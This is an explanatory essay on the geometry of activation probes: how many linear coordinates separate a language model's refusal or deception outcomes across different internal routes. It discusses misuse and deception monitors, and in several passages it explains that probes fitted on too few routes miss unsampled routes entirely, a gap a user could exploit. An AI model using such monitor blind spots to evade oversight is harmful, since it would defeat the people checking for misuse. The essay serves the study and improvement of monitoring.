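# Estimating how many coordinates are needed to separate the outcomes of a model's behaviour switch

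## Behaviour switches, routes and probes

The same large language model can behave differently from one conversation to the next. It may answer one chemistry question and decline another, or state a fact correctly and then misstate it when given a different instruction. Researchers can try to predict which behaviour will appear from the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, and some companies already do this to watch for misuse. It is less clear how many of those numbers a prediction needs when the model can produce the same behaviour in more than one way.

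### Activations and coordinates

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called the activation. Most studies read the activation from the residual stream, a running total in which each layer adds to the list from the layer below. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write what each layer adds as the sum of two parts. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the list at a single position. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so an activation can depend only on the tokens up to and including its own position.

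A researcher therefore has to choose the token position at which to read activations. Zhao and colleagues compare two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model's reply begins. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a study of honest and deceptive answers, collects activations from every layer at the last token of the finished response. Activations read before the reply are used to predict a behaviour, whereas those read after it are used to detect behaviour that has already occurred. A count of coordinates made at one position may not hold at another.

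An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 4,000 numbers whose squares add up to 1. The activation's coordinate along that direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) has the coordinate 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two activations that differ only in their third entry have the same coordinate along this direction, because that entry is multiplied by 0, so telling them apart requires a second direction.

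The hope behind this is that models store meaningful properties along such directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call properties stored this way "linearly represented" and ask whether the truth of a factual statement is one of them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns a coordinate into a prediction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied image-recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers, because a probe measures a layer without affecting the model. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. With weights (2, −1, 0) and a threshold of 3, the activation (3, 1, 2) scores 5, so the probe predicts a refusal. The activation (1, 2, 4) scores 0, so the probe predicts compliance. Rescaled to length 1,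 the weights define a direction, and the rescaled score is the activation's coordinate along it. A linear probe for two outcomes therefore uses one coordinate, however many entries the activation has.

The weights come from labelled examples. Logistic regression, a common method, converts the score into a probability with an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

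A probe with thousands of weights can fit its examples even when the labels have nothing to do with the activations, though. If each activation has *d* entries, a linear probe can sort *d* + 1 examples perfectly under any labelling, unless the examples all lie in one hyperplane. For example, if 200 activations with 4,000 entries each are labelled by coin toss, the probe can get all 200 right, but it will get only about half right on another 200 labelled the same way. Only the second score is informative, so researchers score a probe on held-out data that played no part in the fitting. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, and they suggested reducing the number of features before fitting.

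Careful studies fit the weights on a training set, choose settings such as the layer or threshold on a validation set, and report results from a separate test set. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use no prompt in more than one set. They also draw their test sets from different input distributions, including some absent from training, such as very long prompts. This is a harder test than holding out more prompts of a familiar kind.

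A probe's accuracy depends on the threshold. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on how the probe ranks the cases. AUROC is the chance that a random refusal scores above a random compliance. Suppose three refusals score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three compliances score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The refusal scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

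An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the outcomes in reverse. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a genetics paper, notes that reversing the sign of the score then lifts the AUROC above 0.5. An analyst with labels can make this correction, but a deployed monitor has no labels to show that its score is reversed on some new kind of prompt. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe classifies well at a given threshold. If two refusals score 0.4 and 0.3, two compliances score 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, the AUROC is 1 but the probe misses both refusals.

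### Class means and principal components

The difference of class means is a simpler way to find a direction than fitting weights. Suppose a model refused in two cases, with activations (1, 10) and (1, −10), and complied in two others, with activations (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). The refusals average to (1, 0) and the compliances to (−1, 0). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (2, 0), which rescales to the direction (1, 0). Along this direction, the refusals have coordinate 1 and the compliances −1, so a threshold of 0 separates the two classes.

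Principal components (PCs) don't depend on the labels. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe them as uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The first PC is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later PC captures the most of the remaining variance. In the toy data, the first PC is the second entry, which runs from −10 to 10 and might track prompt length. It takes the same values in both classes, so its AUROC is 0.5 (a tie counts as half). The second PC separates the classes perfectly.

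The example is artificial, but real analyses can go wrong in the same way. An analyst who keeps only the first PC would conclude that these activations contain no information about refusal. One who adds PCs until the probe works would stop at two and might report that refusal needs two coordinates, even though the difference of means separates the outcomes with one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* includes probes of this general design, fitted on the top 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 PCs.

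Methods that use the labels can also disagree. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the data vary along a second property whose direction is not at right angles to the direction of truth. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from that property. The tilted direction classifies that dataset well but is a poorer estimate of the direction along which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark prefer the plain difference of means for finding that direction, and add a correction for the spread of the data when the aim is to classify more examples from the same source. Two studies could therefore compare "the refusal direction" across the same prompts and get different angles only because they fitted it differently.

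### Outcomes and the routes to them

A behaviour switch is a change between distinct, labelled behaviours of a model, and the outcome is the behaviour the model ends up in. Researchers studying how many coordinates are needed to separate the outcomes have looked most closely at refusing and complying. Even for this pair, they have to decide what counts as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues search the response for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", whereas Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, run a separate classifier on the response.

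Behaviour switches also occur in tasks unrelated to safety. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, ask models to list as many animals as they can. Models tend to name several animals of one kind and then jump to another, such as from farm animals to sea animals. The authors record a switch whenever an animal shares no category with the one before it, so a fixed rule labels every step in the list.

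A model can also reach one outcome for different reasons. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model refuses a harmful request to write text that bullies a child. It also refuses a harmless question about the differences between nuclear fission and fusion when the prompt adds an instruction to refuse every request. A route is one of several internal ways to reach the same outcome, so the model has taken two routes if its internal processing differs between these cases.

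Other researchers divide refusal differently. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals on grounds of safety. Joad and colleagues assemble 11 sets of prompts under four headings:

- requests that conflict with safety or content policy;
- requests beyond the model's capabilities;
- requests too vague or incomplete to answer;
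- harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

If every refused prompt in a dataset is harmful and every accepted prompt is harmless, a probe for refusal can score perfectly by detecting only harmfulness. To tell whether its coordinates correspond to the outcome, refusal, or to one of its causes, harmfulness, a study needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues collect both kinds. Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four pools by prompt type and the model's behaviour, and take 50 examples from each for their test set.

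These prompt sets are proxies for routes. Researchers seldom observe a route directly, but they control the prompt, so they group prompts that share a reason for refusing. Studies of truthfulness use similar proxies. Marks and Tegmark write statements about which country a city is in, and a second set that negates them with the word "not". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) write pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgeries.

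How good the stand-in is has to be tested. One way is to look for the circuit, meaning the components of the model and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this for several variants of the same task that differed in syntax or subject matter. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. For some tasks, including arithmetic, no two variants had circuits that each failed on the other's examples. So a change of wording only sometimes brings in a new mechanism. Two prompt families may use the same route, and prompts within one family may use different routes.

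### How many coordinates

The question can now be put exactly: how many coordinates of a model's activations are enough to tell the outcomes apart on every route?

A last toy case shows why "on every route" matters. Suppose the activation is at (0, 0) for ordinary requests, which the model complies with. Harmful requests move it to (4, 0), an instruction to refuse everything moves it to (0, 4), and the model refuses in both cases. A probe trained only on ordinary and harmful requests could put all its weight on the first entry and set a threshold of 2. Its AUROC on held-out requests of the same kinds would be 1, so the test would not reveal that the probe misses every refusal caused by the blanket instruction. A study that samples only some routes tends to report too few coordinates for much the same reason.

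This case is easily fixed by adding the two entries and keeping the threshold at 2, so that one coordinate detects both kinds of refusal. But the two kinds of refusal lie in different directions from compliance, so it would also be fair to say that two coordinates are needed. The right answer depends on how the number is defined, and several definitions are in use.

The practical importance of using enough coordinates is clearest in monitoring. Kramár and colleagues developed probes that read the activations of Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. Such a probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. But a monitor with too few coordinates can catch nearly everything on the routes its designers sampled and miss everything on a route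 they left out, and a user who finds that gap can exploit it repeatedly. Natarajan and colleagues argue for related reasons that organisations should match their deception probes to the particular kinds of deception that worry them.

Adding coordinates as a precaution can lead to overfitting, because each one gives the probe another weight to fit. Joad and colleagues estimate each class mean from 32 prompts. With 63 coordinates, a probe fitted to 32 examples from each of two classes could sort all 64 perfectly under almost any labelling, including a meaningless one. In practice, the accidental patterns a probe fits are usually less extreme than random labels and harder to spot. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier deception probes that fired on fiction and role-play, perhaps because they had picked up the difference between factual and creative writing. Such a probe may do very well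 on held-out examples from its own dataset and still wrongly flag short stories as deceptive.

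## What it means for an outcome to need several coordinates

In the toy case above, one coordinate and two coordinates are both correct answers, depending on what we count. The count closest to everyday probing practice is the number of directions a linear probe uses, which is never more than one for two outcomes.

### Linear probes need only one direction

A linear probe for two outcomes reads only the coordinate along its weight vector, so if any linear probe separates the outcomes, that coordinate alone separates them too. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, describes a linear discriminant function in the same way, as a projection onto a one-dimensional subspace. (A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached from the origin by scaling and adding some given directions.)

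A linear probe uses a single direction even when it is given many coordinates. Suppose a researcher keeps the first 50 principal components of each activation and fits a probe with a weight on each. The 50 weights combine the components into one direction in the original space. If accuracy reaches 95% only when the probe uses all 50 components, the useful direction is spread across them, and projecting the activations onto that direction would give the same accuracy with one coordinate.

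The number of coordinates needed can depend heavily on how they are chosen. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) predicts recordings of people's brain activity from the activations of language models. When the directions were chosen for how well they predicted the recordings, performance levelled off at a mean of 20 dimensions in one dataset. Reaching about the same performance generally took hundreds of principal components. Even the smaller count can exceed one because the study predicts many signals, which would not be possible with a single yes-or-no label.

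A linear classifier may need more directions when there are more outcomes to separate. Suppose a model can refuse, comply or ask for clarification. The classifier gives each outcome a score and predicts the one with the highest score. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so the researcher can subtract the compliance score from all three. The compliance score is then always zero, which leaves two scores to compute, each using one direction. In general, *N* outcomes need at most *N* − 1 directions.

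*Optimal Projections for Gaussian Discriminants* (2020) gives a geometric version of the argument for linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and assumes all the clouds have the same shape. The *N* class means lie in a subspace of *N* − 1 dimensions, and distances to the means within that subspace classify points as well as the full data would. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (2025) explains that directions at right angles to the subspace contribute equally to every class, so they can't help tell the classes apart.

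None of these limits depends on the number of routes to an outcome. A model that can refuse by twenty routes still has only two outcomes, and if a linear probe can separate them at all, it needs only one direction. Getting a count above one requires a different definition of the number of coordinates needed.

### The span dimension

To find the span dimension, a researcher subtracts one outcome's mean activation from the other's for each route, then counts how many of these differences are independent, meaning that none of them can be built by scaling and adding the others. With *K* routes, the span dimension is at most *K*. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) uses a closely related idea, the subspace spanned by all the differences between class means. If compliance is one class and each route to refusal is a separate class, the dimension of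 that subspace is the span dimension.

A few small cases show how the span dimension and the linear probe can give different results. In each case, the activation is always at exactly the same point when the model reaches a given outcome by a given route.

Let outcome A be at (0, 0) and outcome B at (2, 0) on one route and (0, 2) on the other. The two differences between B and A are not multiples of each other, so the span dimension is 2. But the single direction (1, 1), which adds the two entries, separates the outcomes, as it did in the earlier toy case.

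If the B points move to (2, 0) and (−2, 0), their differences from A point in opposite directions along the same line, so the span dimension falls to 1. However, no linear probe can separate A from B. A lies halfway between the two B points, so its score is always the average of theirs and can never be below both or above both. The B points also average to (0, 0), where A is, so the difference of class means is zero and gives no direction to use. One coordinate is still enough if the rule can be two-sided, such as predicting B whenever the first entry is more than 1 away from 0.

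Routes can also differ in their starting point. Suppose the first route has A at (0, 0) and B at (2, 0), while the second occurs only with long prompts, which shift every activation by (2, 10). This puts A at (2, 10) and B at (4, 10) on the second route. The difference between A and B is (2, 0) on both routes, so the span dimension is 1. But B on the first route and A on the second have the same coordinate along that direction, so a probe that reads it will confuse them. One coordinate is still enough to separate the outcomes if the probe reads along (1, −0.2) instead, which gives 0 for both A points and 2 for both B points.

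Marks and Tegmark describe this kind of interference, and here the second property is prompt length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that a probe uses to read it. It finds that linear reading mainly requires each feature's representation vector to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' probe vectors. In the example, prompt length has the representation vector (2, 10), which is at right angles to the probe vector (1, −0.2) because 1 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.

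Noise requires a similar correction. If activations vary more along some directions than others, a good probe gives less weight to the noisy ones. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) multiplies each difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations' entries vary together. For *N* Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the *N* − 1 corrected differences span a subspace that preserves the full Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between every pair of classes. Provided the covariance matrix has an inverse, the correction usually changes the subspace's orientation but not its dimension.

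The guarantee fails when the clouds have different shapes. Suppose refusals and compliances both average 0 along some direction, but refusals vary ten times as much. A coordinate far from 0 on either side is then good evidence of refusal. But the difference of means along this direction is 0, so the span dimension doesn't count it. For classes like these, *Optimal Projections for Gaussian Discriminants* describes an existing method whose subspace includes the differences between the classes' covariance matrices as well as between their means.

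### The central subspace

The central subspace gets round this problem because it is defined by probabilities. Write *x* for the activation and *Y* for the outcome. A subspace *V* is sufficient if *Y* is independent of *x* once the projection of *x* on *V* is known:

P(*Y* | *x*) = P(*Y* | projection of *x* on *V*).

The coordinates in *V* then contain all the information in the activation about the outcome. The central subspace is the smallest such *V*. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, define it as the intersection of all sufficient subspaces. Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, call its dimension the structural dimension and note that estimators often fail to recover the whole subspace when that dimension is above 4. The structural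 dimension differs from the intrinsic dimension, which also counts variation unrelated to the outcome.

The intersection of sufficient subspaces isn't always sufficient. With A at (0, 0) and B at (2, 0) and (0, 2), the direction (1, 1) is sufficient on its own. So is (1, 2), which gives 0 for A and 2 and 4 for the B points. The lines along these directions meet only at the origin, which contains no information, so the example has no central subspace. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes that this can happen even though some sufficient subspace always exists, and that the central subspace is unique when it exists.

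The problem cannot arise if the activations have a probability density and the region where they can occur is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points (a condition cited in *Test function*, 2011). Activations that occur only at isolated points don't meet this condition, but adding even a little Gaussian noise makes them meet it, because the noise can in principle move them anywhere. With the same slight noise in every direction, the cases above have the following counts.

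| Outcome A | Outcome B | Can a linear probe separate them? | Span dimension | Dimension of the central subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | Yes, almost perfectly | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | No | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (2, 10) | (2, 0) and (4, 10) | Yes, almost perfectly | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the central subspace has two dimensions even though a linear probe using one direction makes almost no mistakes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the cases are B, split evenly between its routes. An activation at (1, 0) is halfway between A and one of the B points, and has a one in three chance of being B. An activation at (0.5, 0.5) is almost certainly A. Both have the same coordinate along (1, 1), so that coordinate alone doesn't determine the probability. Activations like these hardly ever occur, but a coordinate counts under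 the definition however rarely it matters. A linear probe can therefore be right nearly all the time even when the central subspace has many dimensions.

A weaker requirement is that the coordinates preserve the best prediction of the outcome, but not necessarily the probability of each outcome. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2025) uses the subspace defined by this requirement, called the central discriminant subspace. Suppose a model probably refuses whenever the first coordinate is positive and probably complies whenever it is negative, while the second coordinate changes the probability of the more likely outcome between 60% and 90%. The first coordinate is enough to predict the more likely outcome, but calculating its probability requires both. A monitor that sends only the most uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore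 need the second coordinate too.

The number of coordinates needed can also depend on how outcomes are labelled. Ghojogh and colleagues cite a result that cutting a graded label into two classes can shrink the central subspace but not enlarge it. So if one study scores compliance from 0 to 10 and another records only whether the score is above 5, the second may find fewer dimensions in the same activations.

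### One nonlinear coordinate is always enough

All the counts so far are of linear coordinates. This restriction is essential because a single nonlinear coordinate can always separate two outcomes. That coordinate is the committor, the probability that a system in a given state will reach outcome B before outcome A. It comes from the study of chemical reactions and other systems that jump between stable states. McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, trace the idea to Onsager's work on pairs of ions recombining.

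The most direct way to estimate the committor is to run many short simulations from the same state, with random starting velocities, and count how many reach B, as described in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (2026). With a language model, one could sample many replies from the same point in a conversation and count the refusals. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) do something similar with a masked diffusion language model, which starts from a fully hidden text and reveals its tokens over many steps. They complete the same partial text repeatedly to estimate the probability that the finished text will satisfy a constraint, such as a structural one.

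When there are two possible outcomes, let *q*(*x*) be the probability of outcome B given the activation *x*. In *Information Thermodynamics of the Transition-Path Ensemble*, Louwerse and Sivak (2022) prove that *q* keeps all the information that the system's state holds about which outcome comes next. If two activations have the same *q*, they give the same probabilities for both outcomes, so learning which of the two occurred doesn't improve the prediction. With *N* outcomes there are *N* probabilities, which must add up to 1, so any *N* − 1 of them determine the last. Accordingly, in *Information thermodynamics of transition paths between multiple mesostates*, Louwerse and Sivak (2023) find that *N* states need at least *N* − 1 degrees of freedom.

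A single number computed nonlinearly from the activation also gives the best possible classifier for two outcomes. *Searching for a source of difference in Gaussian graphical models* (2018) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, the rule that detects the most true cases at a given false-alarm rate thresholds the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the activation is under B divided by how probable it is under A. The committor rises with this ratio, so ranking cases by either gives the highest AUROC that the activations allow.

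The nonlinear count is therefore 1 for every behaviour switch with two outcomes, however many routes the model has, so it contains no information about the geometry of the activations. The informative count is the number of *linear* coordinates a researcher must read to compute the committor, which for two outcomes is the dimension of the central subspace. *The fast committor machine* (Aristoff, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the committor value from the linear subspaces used to estimate it. Its method estimates one committor value for each state by emphasising the low-dimensional linear subspaces that best describe the transition.

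A logistic probe is a restricted kind of committor model. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) passes a function of the state, the logit, through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and fits it to records of which outcome each simulation reached. A logistic probe does the same but makes the strong assumption that the logit is linear in the activation. This holds when outcomes A and B form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, but fails when B lies on both sides of A, because the committor then has to rise in both directions.

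The committor also depends on the researcher's choices. McGibbon and colleagues dispute the claim that it is the perfect coordinate for a reaction, because someone has to draw the boundaries of A and B, and several boundaries may be defensible. Refusal has the same problem, since a search for stock phrases and a trained classifier will label some replies differently. The committor depends too on how the rest of the text is generated. Zhou and colleagues compute two committors for the same partial text, with and without guidance, a technique that pushes the output to match the prompt. For an ordinary language model, changing the sampling settings could change the probability of refusal without changing the activation.

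### The separating dimension

The separating dimension is probably the most useful number for a monitor. It is the smallest number of linear coordinates that a specified kind of classifier needs to predict the outcome within a specified error on every route. It concerns only prediction, and experiments that remove or add directions give other counts, the redundancy count and the steering dimension, which may well differ from it.

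The definition has to specify the kind of classifier because a sufficiently flexible one can separate the outcomes using almost any single coordinate. Suppose 1,000 different activations, with any labels, are projected onto a random direction. Two of them share a coordinate only if the direction is exactly perpendicular to the line between them, which has probability zero. All 1,000 coordinates are therefore different, and a rule that lists which belong to A and which to B makes no mistakes. The list is useless on new activations, so the error has to be measured on held-out data.

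At the other extreme, a linear classifier for two outcomes makes the separating dimension either 1 or undefined. The dimension can exceed 1 only with classifiers between these extremes, such as quadratic rules, small neural networks, or rules that predict B when any one of several coordinates is high. Two studies of the same model could correctly report different separating dimensions if one used quadratic rules and the other a neural network.

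*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies a definition of this kind to language models' representations of words. It looks for the lowest-dimensional subspace in which the best probe for a linguistic property has accuracy within a tolerance α of the best probe on the full representation. The study tries each number of dimensions in turn, training the projection together with a multilayer perceptron. The probe is flexible so that too few dimensions won't be mistaken for too little probe capacity. However, a low number of dimensions then doesn't mean that a simple rule would work, and a monitor that has to run with little compute may need a simple rule.

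A tolerance relative to the full representation also differs from a fixed limit on error. If a probe on the full activations is right 80% of the time and α is 2 percentage points, a subspace that gives 78% passes. No subspace would be good enough for a monitor that must be right 95% of the time. An average can also hide failures on a rare route. If 95% of the refusals in a test set come by one route, a probe can catch all of those, miss every refusal by the other route, and still detect 95% of refusals overall. The definition therefore requires the stated error on every route.

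The number of coordinates needed also depends on the loss used to measure error, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*. They define this number as the smallest number of dimensions at which the expected loss on new data stops falling. With cross-entropy, which scores the predicted probabilities, it is the dimension of the central subspace. With 0–1 loss, which only counts wrong predictions, it is the dimension of the central discriminant subspace. Their definition has no tolerance, so a coordinate counts even if it improves the loss by only a millionth. In the first row of the table, their criterion gives 2 with cross-entropy, whereas a linear classifier with a tolerance of 1% gives 1.

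### Several routes with noise

With realistic amounts of noise, the number of coordinates needed can depend on the tolerance. Suppose outcome A is centred at the origin. Outcome B has *K* equally common routes, each centred at distance 3 from the origin along its own axis, with all the axes at right angles. Every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of A cases and B cases that a rule gets right.

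The best single direction gives equal weight to every axis. Rescaled to length 1, each weight is 1/√*K*, so every route has its centre at 3/√*K* along this direction. A threshold halfway between there and 0 is 3/(2√*K*) standard deviations from each centre, and the normal distribution then gives the accuracy:

| Number of routes | Distance between the outcomes along the best direction | Accuracy |
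|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 9 | 1 | 69% |

No other direction does better on every route. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so at least one weight is no larger than 1/√*K* in size. Along the chosen direction, the route on that weight's axis is at most 3/√*K* from A. A two-sided or more complicated rule can't help with that route, because a halfway threshold is already the best way to tell two equal Gaussian clouds apart.

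Reading more coordinates improves accuracy. With four routes, one possible rule is "predict B if any of the four coordinates is above 2". In an A case, each coordinate is below 2 with probability 0.977, so all four are below 2 with probability 0.977⁴, or about 91%. The rule misses a B case only if the coordinate on the case's own axis, which averages 3, falls below 2 (probability 0.159) and the other three do too (probability 0.933). That happens about 15% of the time, so the rule catches about 85% of B cases. Its balanced accuracy is about 88%, compared with 77% for the best single direction.

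This shows that four coordinates are enough for 88%, but not that four are necessary. Extending the argument about weights implies that if a researcher keeps *d* linear coordinates, the squared distance between the outcomes shrinks to *d*/*K* of its original value or less on at least one route. With four routes, no rule that uses two coordinates can exceed about 86% on every route, so two are too few. For three coordinates the ceiling is about 90%, so some rule might still match the 88%.

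The separating dimension for these four routes therefore depends heavily on the error allowed. If the limit is 25%, one coordinate is enough. If it is 12%, three or four are needed, depending on whether a good enough rule with three exists. If it is 5%, no number of coordinates is enough, because distinguishing even a single route from A has a 7% error rate. The span dimension and the dimension of the central subspace are both four whatever the limit. They would still be four if the noise fell to a tenth of its current level, although one linear probe would then make almost no mistakes on any of the routes.

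## Why leaving out routes lowers the estimate

The counts for the four noisy routes assume that the researcher has cases from every route. Most studies cover only some routes, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can come to refuse or comply. With the 12% limit used above, a researcher who studied one of the four routes would find one coordinate sufficient, although covering all four routes takes three or four coordinates.

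### Fewer routes never need more coordinates

The mistake can't go the other way if the definition requires the stated error on every route. Suppose a researcher finds *d* linear coordinates, and a classifier that reads them, with an error of at most 5% on each of ten routes. The same coordinates and classifier also have an error of at most 5% on any three of those routes, because removing the other seven doesn't affect the cases that remain. The three routes therefore need at most *d* coordinates:

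separating dimension of the sampled routes ≤ separating dimension of all routes.

Both sides of the comparison must use the same kind of classifier, the same error limit, and activations from the same layer and token position. This argument and the worked examples below are original derivations from the definition.

The two sides are equal if coordinates already needed for the sampled routes also separate the outcomes on the missing routes. This may well happen when two prompt families differ only in wording. With linear classifiers, the separating dimension can be undefined for two routes together even though one coordinate is enough for either route alone. This happens when the two routes put B on opposite sides of A, as in an earlier example.

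### When the inequality fails

Studies often report a single error rate for all their test cases. Low error on an easy route can then offset high error on a hard one, so dropping the easy route can raise the estimate.

Suppose every coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the A cases are centred on the origin on both routes. On the hard route, the B cases lie around a circle of radius 4. On the easy route, they lie far out along the first axis. If each route supplies half the B cases, a two-sided rule on the first coordinate has a balanced error of about 11%, so one coordinate meets a 12% limit. On the hard route alone, the best rule for any single coordinate has an error of about 19%, because many points on the circle are near zero on that coordinate. Using both coordinates cuts the error to about 5%, so leaving out the easy route raises the estimate from one to two.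 If the 12% limit applies to each route separately, the estimate is two with or without the easy route.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) defines overall and robust accuracy for image classifiers. Overall accuracy is the expected accuracy on a random case, while robust accuracy is the lowest expected accuracy on any subclass, a finer group within a labelled class. If each route is a subclass, the separating dimension limits robust accuracy.

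The central subspace needs an extra condition. Chiaromonte, Cook and Li (2002), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction in Regressions with Categorical Predictors*, consider data that fall into known groups, such as men and women. Their results imply that each group's central subspace lies inside the pooled one if a case's group adds nothing to the prediction once the other measurements are known. For routes, the condition is that the activation already contains everything about the route that affects the outcome.

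An activation read too early can break this condition. Suppose a model reads a statement, followed by an instruction to answer either honestly or dishonestly, and the outcome is whether it calls the statement true. The activation at the statement's last token can't reflect the instruction, which comes later, but it might have a coordinate for whether the statement is true. The model calls true statements true when told to be honest, and false statements true when told to be dishonest. If the two instructions are equally common, each outcome has a probability of 50% whatever the coordinate's value, so the pooled central subspace has dimension 0. Dropping the dishonest route raises the dimension to 1. The inequality for the separating dimension still holds, because one coordinate is enough to separate the outcomes within either route, but no number of coordinates can separate them when the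 routes are pooled.

### Counting difference vectors

The span dimension can't exceed the number of sampled routes, however many cases the researcher collects on each. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Populations with Structured Heterogeneity* (2022) describes an earlier method with a similar limit. That method gets one direction from a least-squares regression in each subpopulation, then combines the directions into one subspace.

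Pooling the routes before subtracting the means gives only one vector, and so a count of one, however many routes there are. Sliced inverse regression, the method that Huang and colleagues analyse, has the same limit when there are two outcomes. It standardises the activations, averages them within each outcome and looks for directions along which the averages vary. Two averages can vary along only one direction, so the method finds at most one. Chiaromonte and colleagues developed a version that centres and averages the data separately in each group. With two outcomes on each of *m* routes, it can find up to *m* directions.

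Pooling also tilts the probe towards the common routes. Suppose A is at (0, 0), and B is at (2, 0) in 90% of cases and at (0, 2) in the rest. The pooled difference of means is (1.8, 0.2). The common B point scores 3.6 along this direction and the rare one scores 0.4. A threshold halfway between the pooled means is 1.64, so the probe misses every case on the rare route. If the two routes were equally common, the difference would be (1, 1) and the probe would detect both.

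Neuroscientists have met a similar limit. In many experiments, a few principal components account for most of the variation in the average activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, trace this to the simplicity of the tasks. They define a task's complexity as, roughly, the number of different activity patterns that could appear during the experiment, and derive that the dimensionality of the data cannot exceed it. If that limit keeps the dimensionality low, recording more neurons during the same task won't raise it. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) cites related results in which the dimensionality of neural responses roughly equals the number of task conditions. *How the brain might work* (2017) warns that low-dimensional brain signals may be an artefact of overly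 simple tasks. These studies count all variation in activity, including variation unrelated to any outcome, but a refusal study that keeps adding harmful requests of the same kind has much the same problem.

### Rare routes

Even a random sample of a model's behaviour will probably miss rare routes. Suppose 70% of refusals come by one route, 20% by a second, 8% by a third and 2% by a fourth. A route with share *p* is absent from *n* independent refusals with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of routes in the sample is therefore the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* over the four routes.

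| Route's share of refusals | Chance of appearing among 20 refusals | Chance of appearing among 50 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8% | 81% | 98% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% |
| Expected number of routes | 3.1 | 3.6 |

One refusal by a route is also too few to estimate that route's mean. Joad and colleagues use 32 examples for each class mean. A researcher would need about 1,600 refusals in total to expect 32 by the rarest route.

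Leaving out a rare route barely affects the overall score. Suppose each route needs its own coordinate, which catches all the refusals on that route and causes no false alarms. As the researcher adds coordinates, starting with the most common route, pooled recall (the share of all refusals that the probe catches) rises from 70% to 90%, 98% and 100%. The fourth coordinate raises recall on the rarest route from 0% to 100%, but adds only 2 points to pooled recall and 1 point to balanced accuracy. The curve already looks flat at three coordinates, so a researcher who stops there would estimate three instead of four.

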